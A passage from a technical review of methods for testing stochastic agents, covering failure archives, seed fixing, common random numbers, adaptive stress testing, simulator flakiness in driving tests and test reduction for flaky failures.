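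1. Take an entry, rerun it many times, and find the cell that contains its average descriptor. This is the target cell.
2. Make thousands of slightly changed copies of the entry and run each once.
3. Rank the copies. Those that land in the target cell come first, ordered by fitness. The others follow, ordered by how close they land to the center of the cell.
4. Shift the entry's parameters toward those of the higher-ranked copies, then go back to step 2. Do this 75 or 100 times, depending on the task.
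5. After improving all the original entries, choose an empty cell next to one already treated. Copy the neighbor's entry and repeat steps 2 to 4 with the empty cell as the target. Continue until the algorithm has tried every cell.

The ranking in step 3 corresponds to maximizing the average of

$$o_C = \begin{cases} f & \text{if } d \in C \\ f_{\min} - \lVert d - c \rVert & \text{if } d \notin C \end{cases}$$

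where $C$ is the target cell, $c$ its center and $f_{\min}$ the lowest possible fitness. Any run inside the cell therefore scores at least as well as any run outside it. Grillotti and colleagues also prove that raising the probability $P$ of landing in the cell lowers an upper limit on the descriptor variance. If the average descriptor lies in the cell, then

$$\sum_j \operatorname{Var}[d_j] \le D^2 + \alpha\,(1-P)$$

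where $D$ is the largest distance between two points in the cell and $\alpha$ is a limit on the average squared distance from the mean for runs that land outside it.

The tests of ARIA used Arm, Ant and Walker, with archives of 1,024 cells. ARIA raised the coverage of the corrected archive by at least 50% on every task. On Walker, the published scores imply that an average entry landed in its own cell in at least 55% of runs when ARIA started from a MAP-Elites archive, compared with at most about 6% for plain MAP-Elites. Entries also became more reliable on Arm, where every candidate has the same variance. ARIA can still help there by moving an entry's average toward the center of its cell, so the same noise carries the entry out of the cell less often.

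Improving reproducibility sometimes reduced fitness. On Walker, ARIA had a corrected QD-score of 81 when it started from a MAP-Elites archive, while a simpler method that subtracted a penalty for variance scored 186. ARIA scored 248, the best result on that task, when it started from a single well-optimized controller, so its performance depended heavily on the starting point.

ARIA used up to 430 million runs on Arm and Ant and 230 million on Walker, whereas the MAP-Elites archives it started from had taken two million. The other methods compared had the same total budget. Improving one entry on Arm or Ant takes about 410,000 runs. If each run were a 30-second driving scenario, that would take about 142 days on one machine.

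If enough simulations could be run, ARIA could turn an unreliable failure into a more reliable one, for example by moving the other car slightly closer in scenario S. This would create a different test case, so an engineer should keep the original as well. Step 1 would also need to change. The average impact speed in S is 8 m/s, and the slow and fast collisions are equally far from it, so the ranking would not favor either. Using the cell of a recorded failure as the target would avoid this, and ARIA would then raise the recurrence rate of that failure.

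### A failure search that rewards consistency

Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025), in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, selected for reproducibility in a search for failures. They looked for terrain that a simulated two-legged robot, Cassie, crosses badly. Small changes in the robot's starting state could lead to very different descriptors on the same terrain, which made such terrains unreliable as tests. They therefore ran the robot 20 times on each terrain and used the fitness

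$$\sum_j \operatorname{mean}(\text{pen}_j) - \sum_j \operatorname{std}(\text{pen}_j) - 2u$$

The penalties $\text{pen}_j$ measure five kinds of bad behavior, such as stumbling or turning the wrong way. The term $u$ is the share of runs in which the robot's pelvis doesn't hit the ground, except that it is set to zero if the pelvis never hits the ground in any run. Five axes of the archive record how much each penalty contributed to the total. The sixth records whether the pelvis hit the ground in at least one of the 20 runs.

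The final archive held 930 terrains, 598 of them with a collision. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues also ran the search without the standard-deviation term and reran the terrains from both archives 40 times. Penalties varied much less on the terrains from the search with the term. The comparison included only one search of each kind, but the difference was large.

Their fitness measure penalizes rare collisions, but their collision axis can keep terrains that cause them in the archive. If the robot falls in one run out of 20, the terrain loses 1.9 points of fitness through $u$, which is a lot compared with the archive's average fitness of about 4.7. But that fall also moves the terrain into the half of the archive reserved for collisions, where it no longer competes with terrains on which the robot never fell. It can stay there until the search finds a fitter terrain with a similar mix of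 penalties.

### Two failures under different rules

Two invented test cases for a driving agent, R and M, illustrate the choice of rule. In R, the agent crashes catastrophically in 1% of runs and drives safely in the rest. In M, it scrapes a curb every time. The crash has a severity of 1,000, the scrape 5 and a safe run 0. Both test cases compete for the same cell, and the table assumes that the search has access to their true distributions.

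| Rule | R | M | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest variance | 9,900 | 0 | M |
| Average minus standard deviation | −89.5 | 5 | M |
| Recurrence rate of at least 50% | 1% | 100% | M |
| 95% quantile of severity | 0 | 5 | M |
| Expected severity | 10 | 5 | R |
| Average of the worst 5% of runs | 200 | 5 | R |
| Worst case | 1,000 | 5 | R |
| Pareto front of severity and recurrence rate | 1,000 at 1% | 5 at 100% | both |

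Subtracting the standard deviation can give a test case a higher score for being less dangerous. If M also led to the catastrophic crash in 1% of runs, its average severity would rise from 5 to about 15, but its score would fall from 5 to −84. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) describes a similar fault in a common rule for choosing robot controllers. The rule adds the variance of the cost to the average cost, and it can reject a controller whose cost is never higher than the alternative's and is sometimes lower.

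Expected severity depends heavily on the scale. If the crash counted as 400 instead of 1,000, R would average 4 and rank below M. Majumdar and Pavone express all costs in money, which at least gives such comparisons a definite meaning. A cap on severity causes the same problem. In Fontaine and Nikolaidis's robot-arm experiment, no run could score more than ten seconds, so a failure in 1% of runs would have added at most a tenth of a second to the average.

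A minimum recurrence rate is easy to explain, and some tests of language-model agents already use one. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checks an error by running the agent on at least three new tasks that share the suspected cause but differ in other details. An error that recurs in at least two-thirds of these tasks is classified as agent behavior, and one that recurs in none is called task-specific. The search runs each task three times and counts the task if the error recurs at least once. With exactly three tasks, an error that independently recurs in 30% of runs would be classified as agent behavior about 73% of the time. An error that recurs in 1% of runs would be classified as agent behavior about 0.3% of the time and as task-specific about 91% of the time, even though its cause was present in every task.

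A quantile does not reflect how bad the outcomes beyond its cutoff are. The 95% quantile of R is zero, but the 99.5% quantile is 1,000. Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which a quantile rule selects an option with a loss of 10 billion in 20% of runs over one whose loss is never more than 3. They recommend measures such as conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes and appears in the table as the "worst 5%" row.

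Quantiles can also miss failures that add up. If two independent failures each occur in 3% of runs, both have a 95% quantile of zero. But an agent that meets both situations fails about 5.9% of the time, which is above the 5% cutoff. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a survey of risk measures, notes the general weakness that under a quantile rule, the measured risk of a combination can exceed the sum of the individual risks.

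Scoring by the worst case keeps R, but that score can only rise as a test case gets more runs, so it favors whichever test case the search has rerun most. Like plain MAP-Elites, it also tends to keep elites that scored well by luck.

A Pareto front avoids the need to choose between R and M during the search. Severity should then be averaged over failing runs only. With expected severity, the recurrence rate would count twice, and a crash of severity 400 would score lower than M on both measures.

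### Failures to debug and failures to count

Engineers have good reasons to prefer M. They can replay it, watch what goes wrong, change the agent and see at once whether the change worked. If they tried to fix R and the fix did nothing, they would still have about a 37% chance of seeing no crash in 100 runs.

Reliable failures may also be useful for training. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues trained Cassie's controller further on a mixture of hand-made terrains and terrains from their archive. The controller then crossed unseen terrains from the archive without a collision in 95.7% of runs. Further training on hand-made terrains alone gave 74.3%, and replacing half of those with difficult random terrains gave 87.6%. But they didn't train a controller on terrains that caused less consistent failures, so the experiment doesn't show that consistency caused the improvement.

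For a safety assessment, R is the more important finding. If a fleet of cars met this situation 1,000 times a day, about ten of those encounters would end in catastrophic crashes. Requirements for such agents often take the form of a probability. *ProbTest* (2025), which presents a method for testing programs that behave randomly, uses a game in which an agent crosses a frozen lake. One requirement is that the agent must, with probability 0.99, avoid falling into holes. If the agent fell in 2% of runs from some starting state, it would violate that requirement, but a search that demands a recurrence rate of 50% would discard that state.

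Dropping rare failures has the advantage of removing chance failures. If the agent crashes in 1% of runs in every ordinary situation, R is a chance failure. If it ordinarily crashes in 0.01% of runs, R is 100 times as dangerous as usual and well worth keeping. A sensible minimum recurrence rate therefore depends on the agent's ordinary failure rate, and a fixed threshold such as 50% is far too high for severe failures.

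Of these rules, a Pareto front of severity and recurrence rate seems best suited to a failure archive. An engineer can sort the archive by recurrence rate to find something to debug, and a safety team can sort the same archive by severity. The 2024 results support Pareto fronts only for controllers, and those experiments ran every candidate 32 times. R would have only about a 28% chance of crashing at least once in 32 runs. A failure search could save runs and avoid losing R by rerunning only test cases that have already failed and keeping the original crash on record.

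## Fixing the seed, and making chance part of the test case

Resampling methods use simulator time to measure how much runs vary. Agent testers more often remove the variation by fixing the seed of the random-number generator, so that every test case has a single outcome.

### One seed for every test

Mazouni and colleagues treated the testing of trained policies as a quality-diversity problem. They fixed all of the simulator's randomness, so each input gave one trajectory and one pass-or-fail result. They recorded the results in a 50-by-50 grid and repeated every experiment ten times. MAP-Elites made large gains over random testing in Lunar Lander. It also found about 30% more failing test cases than random testing in Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot on rough ground, and up to 12% more in Taxi, a simple grid world. Lunar Lander was the only environment where its failures filled clearly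 more cells than those found by random testing.

Fixing the randomness narrowed what these tests could find. Lunar Lander normally varies the ground around the landing pad, but here every test had the same ground and only the initial push changed. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the failed runs ended in such similar states because the craft touched down in many different places and then hit the same edge of the terrain. If so, many of the filled cells result from a single feature of that terrain. They acknowledge that their search covers only the faults that appear under the given seed, and leave random environments to future work.

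Later papers have kept the practice. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) define a test case as a starting state paired with a key that determines every pseudorandom draw in the simulator. If a policy chooses its actions at random, they make it always take the most probable one. They run several policies on each test case and keep it only if at least one policy passes, which proves that the task is solvable. The proof holds only for that state with that key, because the same state might be unsolvable with another key.

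In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) vary the seed when they generate test cases but execute all of them under one fixed seed. Their agents were well trained and failed between 56 and 226 of 100,000 random tests. For some agents the failing starting states formed solid blocks, and for others they were isolated points. A block probably reflects a weakness in the agent. In a simulator that is random during the run, an isolated point could equally reflect a weakness or an unlucky seed, and finding out which would require rerunning the test under a second seed.

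Repeating a whole search with several seeds measures how much a method's total depends on luck, but not how often any one failure would recur. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) ran six testing methods five times each with different seeds. On the driving simulator CARLA, the quality-diversity method found 195 distinct crashes on average, with a standard deviation of 68% of the mean. They also count two crashes as distinct if either the start or the trajectory differs. In a simulator that varies between runs, rerunning one start could therefore add several "distinct" crashes to the total.

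### What a fixed seed provides and what it hides

Let $F(x, s)$ be 1 if test case $x$ fails under seed $s$ and 0 if it passes. The failure rate of the test case is the average over all seeds:

$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}_s[F(x, s)]$$

A search with a fixed seed $s_0$ observes only $F(x, s_0)$. If the seed controls all the randomness, every run of a test case gives the same result. An engineer can then replay a failure exactly, pause it and inspect each step. One run per test case is enough, so the whole budget can go to new test cases. The descriptor never changes, so each entry stays in its cell and two people who rerun the archive get the same coverage and QD-score.

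The disadvantage of fixing the seed is that $F(x, s_0) = 1$ is compatible with almost any failure rate. A scenario that fails in 1% of seeds can produce the same entry as one that always fails. If an agent's failures are pure chance, as when every test case fails in 1% of seeds, all the recorded failures recur on every replay under the old seed, but only about one in 100 recurs under a new seed. An engineer who checks a failure by running the test again won't see the problem, because the rerun repeats the same random draws. For the same reason, correcting the archive with 512 reruns under the same seed would change nothing.

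Scenario S, the invented cut-in, ends in a collision in 30% of runs. The choice of seed determines, for every rerun, whether S is missing from the archive, in the slow cell or in the fast one. A team that picked another seed could get a different but equally reproducible archive.

One seed can also distort a whole region of the archive. If the seed makes the other driver brake hard after four seconds, it may do so in every test case. The search can then fill many cells with failures that all depend on that braking.

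Researchers who train models face a similar problem. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) classifies using a single fixed seed "for replicability" as risky, and reports risky uses of seeds in more than half of 85 papers on language processing.

### Failures that vanish without a repair

A fixed seed is least reliable when the engineer changes the agent and reruns the old failure to see whether the change worked. The program takes the next number from the seed's list whenever it needs one. Suppose the 57th number made the other driver cut in during the original run. The new version of the agent brakes slightly earlier, so one more car comes within sensor range and the simulated lidar uses one extra number. The other driver now gets the 58th number and stays in lane. The crash no longer happens, although the agent would handle the cut-in no better than before.

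*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) analyzes this problem in epidemic simulations. In its example, a modeler adds a placebo vaccine. The program still draws a random number for each recipient to check whether the vaccine protects them, so every later event gets a different number and the epidemic takes another course.

In agent testing, the effect is large when failures are rare. If a change shifts the random draws but leaves the failure rate at 1%, the old seed effectively gives a fresh draw, and the test passes 99% of the time. For scenario S, it passes 70% of the time. The same shift can make a harmless change appear to cause a new crash.

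One remedy is to give each kind of event its own list, such as one for sensors and one for traffic. An extra lidar reading then leaves the other drivers alone, but an extra car can still shift the numbers for the rest of the traffic. Buffalo and colleagues prefer to compute each number directly from the seed and a label for the event:

$$U_e = g(s, \text{event}_e)$$

The label might be "car 7, lane-change decision, step 143". That decision then gets the same random number no matter what happened earlier in the run. The placebo also works as a quick check for a driving simulator. A tester adds a random draw that the program never uses and reruns a few test cases. If any result changes, the draws depend on the order of execution. If no result changes, the draws may still depend on it.

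Even perfectly matched draws show only that the change prevents the crash under that one seed. Estimating the new failure rate still requires runs with other seeds.

### The same seeds for every candidate, fresh seeds for checking

A search can keep much of the convenience of fixed seeds by running every candidate on the same small set of seeds, such as ten, and recording the share of runs that fail. Each candidate still gets a repeatable result, and the recorded share shows whether a test case fails on all ten seeds or only one. Each test case then takes ten runs, so 5,000 runs cover 500 test cases.

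Sharing the seeds also makes comparisons more precise, because both candidates face the same luck. Statisticians call this method common random numbers, and Buffalo and colleagues explain the gain in terms of variance. If $A$ and $B$ are the two candidates' outcomes under one seed, the average difference over $M$ seeds has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\,\sigma_{AB}}{M}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two outcomes. The covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ measures how much they vary together, and it is zero for independent runs. Suppose a repair lowers the collision rate in scenario S from 30% to 20%. With independent runs, the numerator is 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37. If the draws match and the repair prevents some collisions and causes none, the covariance is 0.14 and the numerator falls to 0.09. The engineer needs about a quarter as many runs for the same precision.

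The gain depends on using each random number for the same purpose in both runs. If one scenario contains an extra car and all events draw from one list of numbers, the same seed may give the two runs unrelated random outcomes. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) describes implausible differences between disease simulations when their draws were misaligned, and some applications that needed far fewer runs once the draws matched.

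Luck still affects a search that uses a shared set of seeds, because the search selects test cases that do badly on those particular seeds. If 10,000 test cases each fail in 1% of seeds, about 43 of them will fail on at least two of the ten shared seeds and appear to have a failure rate of 20% or more. To correct for this, the tester reserves a second set of seeds, much as machine learning researchers keep test data out of training. The tester uses these seeds only after the search has finished, and computes failure rates and corrected cells from those runs alone. If the tester then uses the results to choose which entries to keep, the scores of the chosen entries are again too high on average, and another check needs new seeds.

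The search can also vary the seed along with the scenario. This finds more failures, but it also rewards trying many seeds. A scenario that fails in 1% of seeds has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 tries, and the archive would record only the seed that failed. Mutation also can't improve a seed gradually, because adjacent seeds such as 41 and 42 produce unrelated random numbers. It is better to search over the random events themselves and record how probable they are.

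### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing does this. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give a full account of the method, which Lee and others first proposed in 2015. It looks for the most likely way for a given starting situation to end in failure. At each time step $t$, the simulator is subject to a disturbance $x_t$, such as a sensor error or another driver's maneuver, and a model gives its probability density $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ in the current state $s_t$. The goal is

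$$\max_{x_0, \ldots, x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

where $E$ is the set of failure states. Without the probability term, the search could always succeed in a trivial way, for instance by having an oncoming car swerve into the agent's lane at the last moment.

A second program, the adversary, learns by reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances. At every step it receives a reward of $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$. At the end it receives a bonus if the run failed, or a penalty equal to how far the run was from failing. Adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the densities, so once the adversary can cause a failure, it gets a higher reward by finding a more probable one.

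Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had only a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't read or set. The adversary therefore chose a new seed at each step, and the simulator turned the seed into a disturbance. Each search produced a list of seeds that replays the whole encounter. Because the random number generator restarts at every step, an extra draw in one step can't change the numbers drawn in later ones.

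The only random part of these simulations was how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction. In 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, the search found a near collision, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time. With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received the same instruction to climb, a rare fault that the developers were already working on.

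The method also suits comparisons between versions. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in parallel on the same seeds and rewarded the adversary when only one of them failed. The search started from 2,700 situations and found 28 encounters in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed. Once the aircraft behave differently in the two simulators, the same seed can produce different disturbances, so some of these differences may be due to luck rather than the systems.

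In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) found more failures, and more likely ones, than their baselines did. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships.

A test on a commercial self-driving truck comes closest to scenario S. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car cutting in ahead of the truck and added errors to the car's perceived position. Ordinary random errors produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, while the trained adversary caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. It also caused a collision in all 200 runs in which the cut-in distance was five meters longer or shorter, so the failure didn't depend on one exact layout.

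Archiving that 94.6% as a recurrence rate would be wrong, because it is the adversary's success rate and the truck would crash far less often under ordinary errors. The adversary's failures all resembled one another. A second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous error sequences found so far, caused collisions in only 3.1% of its runs, but those collisions were more varied and required errors that were much less improbable. Each one cost about 52 cents of computing to find, compared with 2 cents for the adversary's.

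### How to read a recorded likelihood

A recorded likelihood is useful for ranking failures, but it isn't a failure rate. For independent Gaussian errors, measured in standard deviations as $z_t$, the log density is a constant minus $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t z_t^2$. One error of three standard deviations lowers it by 4.5, and ten errors of one standard deviation lower it by 5, so a crash that needs the ten smaller errors ranks slightly below one that needs the single large error. But the noise in an ordinary 200-step run lowers it by about 100. The "most likely" failure is therefore often a run with almost no noise except where the crash needs it, which is unlike any run that would occur in practice.

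The ranking is fair only when the disturbance sequences have the same length and noise model, because each extra step multiplies a sequence's likelihood by another density. The failure rate depends on the total probability of all the sequences that end in failure, so a scenario with thousands of moderately unlikely routes to a crash can be more dangerous than one with a single, more likely route.

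Adaptive stress testing returns the most likely failure it can find, but a failure archive needs many kinds of failure. A search could meet both goals by storing the disturbances with each test case and keeping the most likely failure in each cell. Scenario S would then have one entry in the slow cell and one in the fast cell, each with the driver behavior or sensor errors that produced it. Measuring the recurrence rates would still require ordinary runs with fresh seeds.

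### Replay when the seed doesn't control everything

All of these methods except plain resampling need control over the randomness. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that every random process in the simulator depends on the seed. CARLA's pedestrians violate this assumption, as do game engines whose results vary with processor load. An agent that runs on a company's server also violates it, because the tester can't control how the server batches requests.

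Storing the disturbances is somewhat safer than storing a seed. A new version of a software library may turn the same seed into different numbers, but a stored sensor error of 1.2 meters stays the same. Warner and colleagues could inject their errors from outside and treat the truck's software as a closed box. Any other random values in the simulator would still vary.

Where neither seeds nor disturbances are available, a log of the original run can recover part of the failure. How much depends on what the engineer replays:

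| Replayed | What it recovers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, with the agent running | the whole run, including the agent's reactions | fails if anything ignores the seed |
| Recorded actions, without the agent | the failure itself, if the simulator is repeatable | no information on how often the agent would act this way |
| Recorded observations, given to the agent | how often the agent makes the same choice at a given step | later observations no longer fit once the agent acts differently |
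| Recorded states | a view of what happened, and new descriptors | no new behavior to test |

Replaying actions works well for a remote agent in a repeatable simulator. If a language model deleted the wrong file on its twelfth step, an engineer can run its twelve recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and reproduce the deletion without querying the model. To estimate how often the model would repeat the mistake, the engineer can send it the history of the first eleven steps 100 times and count the replies that delete the file. This gives the failure rate only for that step with that history. The agent may rarely reach step twelve with the same history, and the provider may replace the model in the meantime.

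The same technique works poorly when the simulator varies. A driving agent steers back when it sees the car drifting, but a replay repeats the recorded steering commands regardless. If the other car arrives half a second late, the recorded braking happens at the wrong moment, and the replay may fail to reproduce the crash or produce a different one.

Some testing tools already collect the necessary records. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) present *Gimitest*, an open-source tool that wraps the two functions standard environments use to start a run and advance it by one step. It can log the state, action, next state and reward at every step. They haven't yet studied it with separate simulators such as CARLA, where seeds are least reliable and such logs would help most.

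## Confirming a failure: reruns, prediction of flakiness and test reduction

An engineer can use a stored seed or log to see what happened in the recorded run. To learn whether the failure would happen again, the engineer has to rerun the test case with fresh randomness and count the failures. That count depends on which failures the engineer treats as the same as the original.

### What counts as the same failure

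Suppose the archive holds scenario S, the invented cut-in that ends in a collision in 30% of runs, in its slow cell after a crash at about 4 m/s. An engineer could require any of four things to match on a rerun:

| What has to match | Recurrence rate of S |
|---|---|
| The trace, meaning every observation and action | about 0% |
| The cell in the archive | 15% |
| The violated requirement, here "no collision" | 30% |
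| The cluster of similar outcomes | 15% if slow and fast collisions form two clusters, 30% if they form one |

Matching traces is too strict for many simulators. In the CARLA study by Osikowicz and colleagues, for example, reruns of all 220 scenarios diverged. Reruns can instead be matched by cell, since the archive already defines the cells, but the cell edges are arbitrary. If the slow collisions happened at around 5 m/s, on the edge between two cells, about half would land on each side. The rate for the same cell would drop to 7.5%, even though the agent would behave just as consistently. Matching the violated requirement avoids this problem but treats a light bump and a severe crash as the same failure.

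Clusters follow the data and so have no fixed edges, but they depend on the clustering method. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta describe a wheeled robot whose failures varied with a standard deviation of only 5 cm. K-means, which assigns each result to the nearest of several centers, split these failures into three clusters. A Gaussian mixture, which models the results as overlapping bell-shaped groups, found one. If the three clusters were equal in size, the recurrence rate would be a third of the rate with one cluster.

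For a safety assessment, the violated requirement is usually the right choice. For debugging, clusters are more useful, because two kinds of crash may need different repairs. In both cases, the engineer should choose the definition before seeing the reruns, to avoid the temptation to pick the one that gives the highest rate.

### How many reruns it takes to see a failure again

*ProbTest* calculates the number of runs from two values that the tester chooses: a failure probability $p$ that the test should be able to detect, and an acceptable risk $\epsilon$ of missing it. It uses the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get every kind of coupon at least once. The two coupons here are a passing run and a failing run. ProbTest takes the smallest number of runs $k$ for which

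$$(1-p)^k + p^k < \epsilon$$

The first term is the probability that no run fails, and the second is the probability that every run fails. For $p = 1\%$ and $\epsilon = 2\%$, 390 runs are needed. At the same $\epsilon$, 11 runs of scenario S are needed to see another collision of any kind, and 25 to see another slow one.

ProbTest stops at the first failing run and reports a violation, which can be misleading when the requirement allows some failures. An agent that fails in 0.5% of runs meets a limit of 1%, but it has an 86% chance of failing at least once in 390 runs. If all 390 runs pass, this means that an agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would have had at least a 98% chance of failing at least once, not that the failure rate is 98% likely to be below 1%.

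For an archived failure, the formula is most useful for deciding when to stop trying to reproduce it. If 390 fresh runs all pass, the failure is probably very rare, or the original run differed in some way. To estimate a recurrence rate, the engineer should complete all the planned runs instead of stopping at the first failure, and exclude the run that put the test case in the archive.

### Five driving set-ups, ten runs per test

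In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured how much results change on reruns, using four driving systems across two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG. CARLA's built-in autopilot relies mainly on a simple feedback controller. Pylot combines several neural networks with a conventional controller, and Transfuser uses a single network for the whole task. They tested the fourth system, BeamNG's built-in driver, both in a small town with other traffic and on an empty single-lane road from a testing competition.

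They fixed the seeds and settings they could control and ran each randomly generated test ten times. In the four set-ups with traffic, they scored lane keeping, distance to other cars, distance to fixed objects, and whether the car reached its destination. On the empty road, they scored only lane keeping.

They distinguish soft flakiness, the difference between a test's highest and lowest score over its reruns, from hard flakiness, where a test passes in some runs and fails in others. The table counts soft flakiness only if it exceeds 5% of the largest difference for that requirement and set-up. The ranges are across requirements, and the percentages come from the paper's counts.

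| Set-up | Tests | Soft flaky | Hard flaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 4–65% | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1,000 | 4–23% | 0–6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 100 | 4–98% | 0–40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, town | 1,000 | 46–68% | 23–74% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty road | 1,000 | 13% | 1% |

Soft flakiness can be nearly universal and still harmless. Transfuser's 98% is for the distance left to the destination, where the largest difference was only 0.08 and no test changed its verdict. (The paper's introduction gives 68% as the highest soft rate, which leaves Transfuser out.)

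The clearest comparison is between the two BeamNG set-ups, which use the same simulator and driver. Hard flakiness was 1% on the empty road and at least 23% in town, so the complexity of the scene matters a great deal. Amini and colleagues also conclude that CARLA is less flaky than BeamNG, and that a modular system such as Pylot is less flaky than a single network. The evidence for these two conclusions is weaker, because the simulators' built-in drivers are different programs and the second conclusion compares only one system of each type.

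Some testers discard flaky tests. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022) tested lane keeping on empty roads and found that 1 to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on how they defined a failure. Discarding so few tests changes little, but in the BeamNG town the same policy would remove up to three-quarters of the tests.

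It would also remove real failures. Two researchers on Amini's team watched videos of ten reruns for each of 40 flaky CARLA tests. Only one test had a physically impossible run, in which the streets disappeared. In 11 others, cars became unstable, for instance by suddenly turning in circles. In the remaining 28, the runs looked like normal driving with small differences, such as a car hitting another in some runs and missing it in others.

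### What reruns add to a search

Amini and colleagues then compared a random search that ran each test once with one that ran each test ten times and kept the worst score. They repeated each search 20 times with 50 tests each time, for 1,000 tests per search. The table shows the number of failing tests next to the number of hard flaky tests from the earlier experiment. It omits two requirements that Pylot never violated.

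| Set-up and requirement | Hard flaky | Failed at least once in ten runs | Failed in a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA autopilot, lane | 60 | 611 | 203 |
| CARLA autopilot, other cars | 66 | 645 | 0 |
| CARLA autopilot, objects | 163 | 888 | 122 |
| CARLA autopilot, destination | 40 | 489 | 225 |
| Pylot, lane | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Pylot, other cars | 64 | 66 | 19 |
| BeamNG town, lane | 669 | 669 | 240 |
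| BeamNG town, other cars | 744 | 744 | 712 |
| BeamNG town, objects | 328 | 328 | 325 |
| BeamNG town, destination | 227 | 227 | 129 |

The Pylot figures for other cars are close to scenario S. If 66 tests fail at least once in ten runs and 19 of them fail when each is run once, their average failure rate is about 29%. In the BeamNG town, the matching counts suggest that every failing test also passed at least once.

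The figures for CARLA's autopilot are inconsistent. If 645 tests came too close to another car at least once, and only about 66 passed in some runs and failed in others, then nearly 580 failed every time. Single runs should have found those failures, but they found none. The largest gains in the table are therefore the least trustworthy.

The comparison also favors reruns, because the ten-run search used ten times as many simulations. If the single-run search had spent that many simulations on new random tests, it would have found about ten times as many failures. In eight of the ten rows, that is more than the ten-run search found. Reruns are useful because they show which failures recur, but the ten-run search kept only the worst score and lost that information. Recording how many of the ten runs failed would have preserved it without extra simulator time.

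### Predicting flakiness from one run

Reruns are slow. A single Pylot test took 5.6 minutes on average, so Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from one run whether a test was soft flaky on at least one requirement. The inputs were the test's settings, such as the cars' positions and target speeds, and the scores from that run.

Precision is the share of tests labeled flaky that are flaky, and recall is the share of flaky tests that the classifier finds. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. Amini and colleagues compared the classifiers with a simple rule that runs a test twice and calls it flaky if the scores differ by more than the threshold. The last column adds a cruder comparison, the F1 score for calling every test flaky, calculated from the soft flakiness counts.

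| Set-up | Precision | Recall | F1, classifier | F1, two-run rule | F1, always "flaky" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA autopilot | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.54 | at least 0.78 |
| Pylot | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.37 to 0.59 |
| BeamNG town | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.83 | at least 0.81 |

The classifier is clearly useful for Pylot. In the other two set-ups, most tests are flaky, so labelling every test flaky would score well and may come close to the classifier's score. The F1 score of 0.85 for CARLA's autopilot is doubtful, since a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.93 would give 0.91.

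Collecting the training data also takes a lot of machine time. Each classifier was trained on 1,000 tests with ten runs each, which for Pylot takes about 39 days on one machine. The same 10,000 runs would be enough to rerun each of 500 archived failures 20 times. Amini and colleagues expect that a classifier may not work for another simulator or driving system, so training one is worthwhile only if the team tests the same simulator and driving system for a long time. Archived failures are also extreme cases, and a classifier trained on random tests may do worse on them.

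Predicting whether a test is flaky can help to decide which tests to rerun, but it doesn't replace measuring a recurrence rate, because tests that fail in 30% and 90% of runs are both flaky. In one experiment, a search reran a test only as long as classifiers predicted that it was flaky, up to ten times. This took between 3,631 and 4,420 simulations per set-up instead of 10,000. The search found more severe results than when it ran each test once, but less severe results than when it ran every test ten times.

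### Why ordinary test reduction breaks down

Even a failure that recurs can be hard to understand if it comes at the end of a long run. Delta debugging, a method by Zeller and Hildebrandt, shortens a failing test automatically. It removes part of the test and runs the rest. If the failure still happens, the method keeps the shorter test and cuts again. Otherwise it tries a different or smaller cut.

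Each decision to keep a cut depends on a single run. If the failure occurs in 30% of runs, a harmless cut seems to remove it 70% of the time, and three harmless cuts in a row are all accepted only 2.7% of the time. A cut that makes the failure much rarer can also be accepted by luck.

Valle and colleagues replace the single run with a statistical comparison:

1. Run the original test 30 times, group the failures into clusters, and choose the largest cluster as the target.
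2. Remove everything after the failure, then cut away the first half of what remains.
3. Run the shortened test 30 times and count the failures that belong to the target cluster.
4. Accept the cut if the target failure is still frequent enough and looks similar enough.
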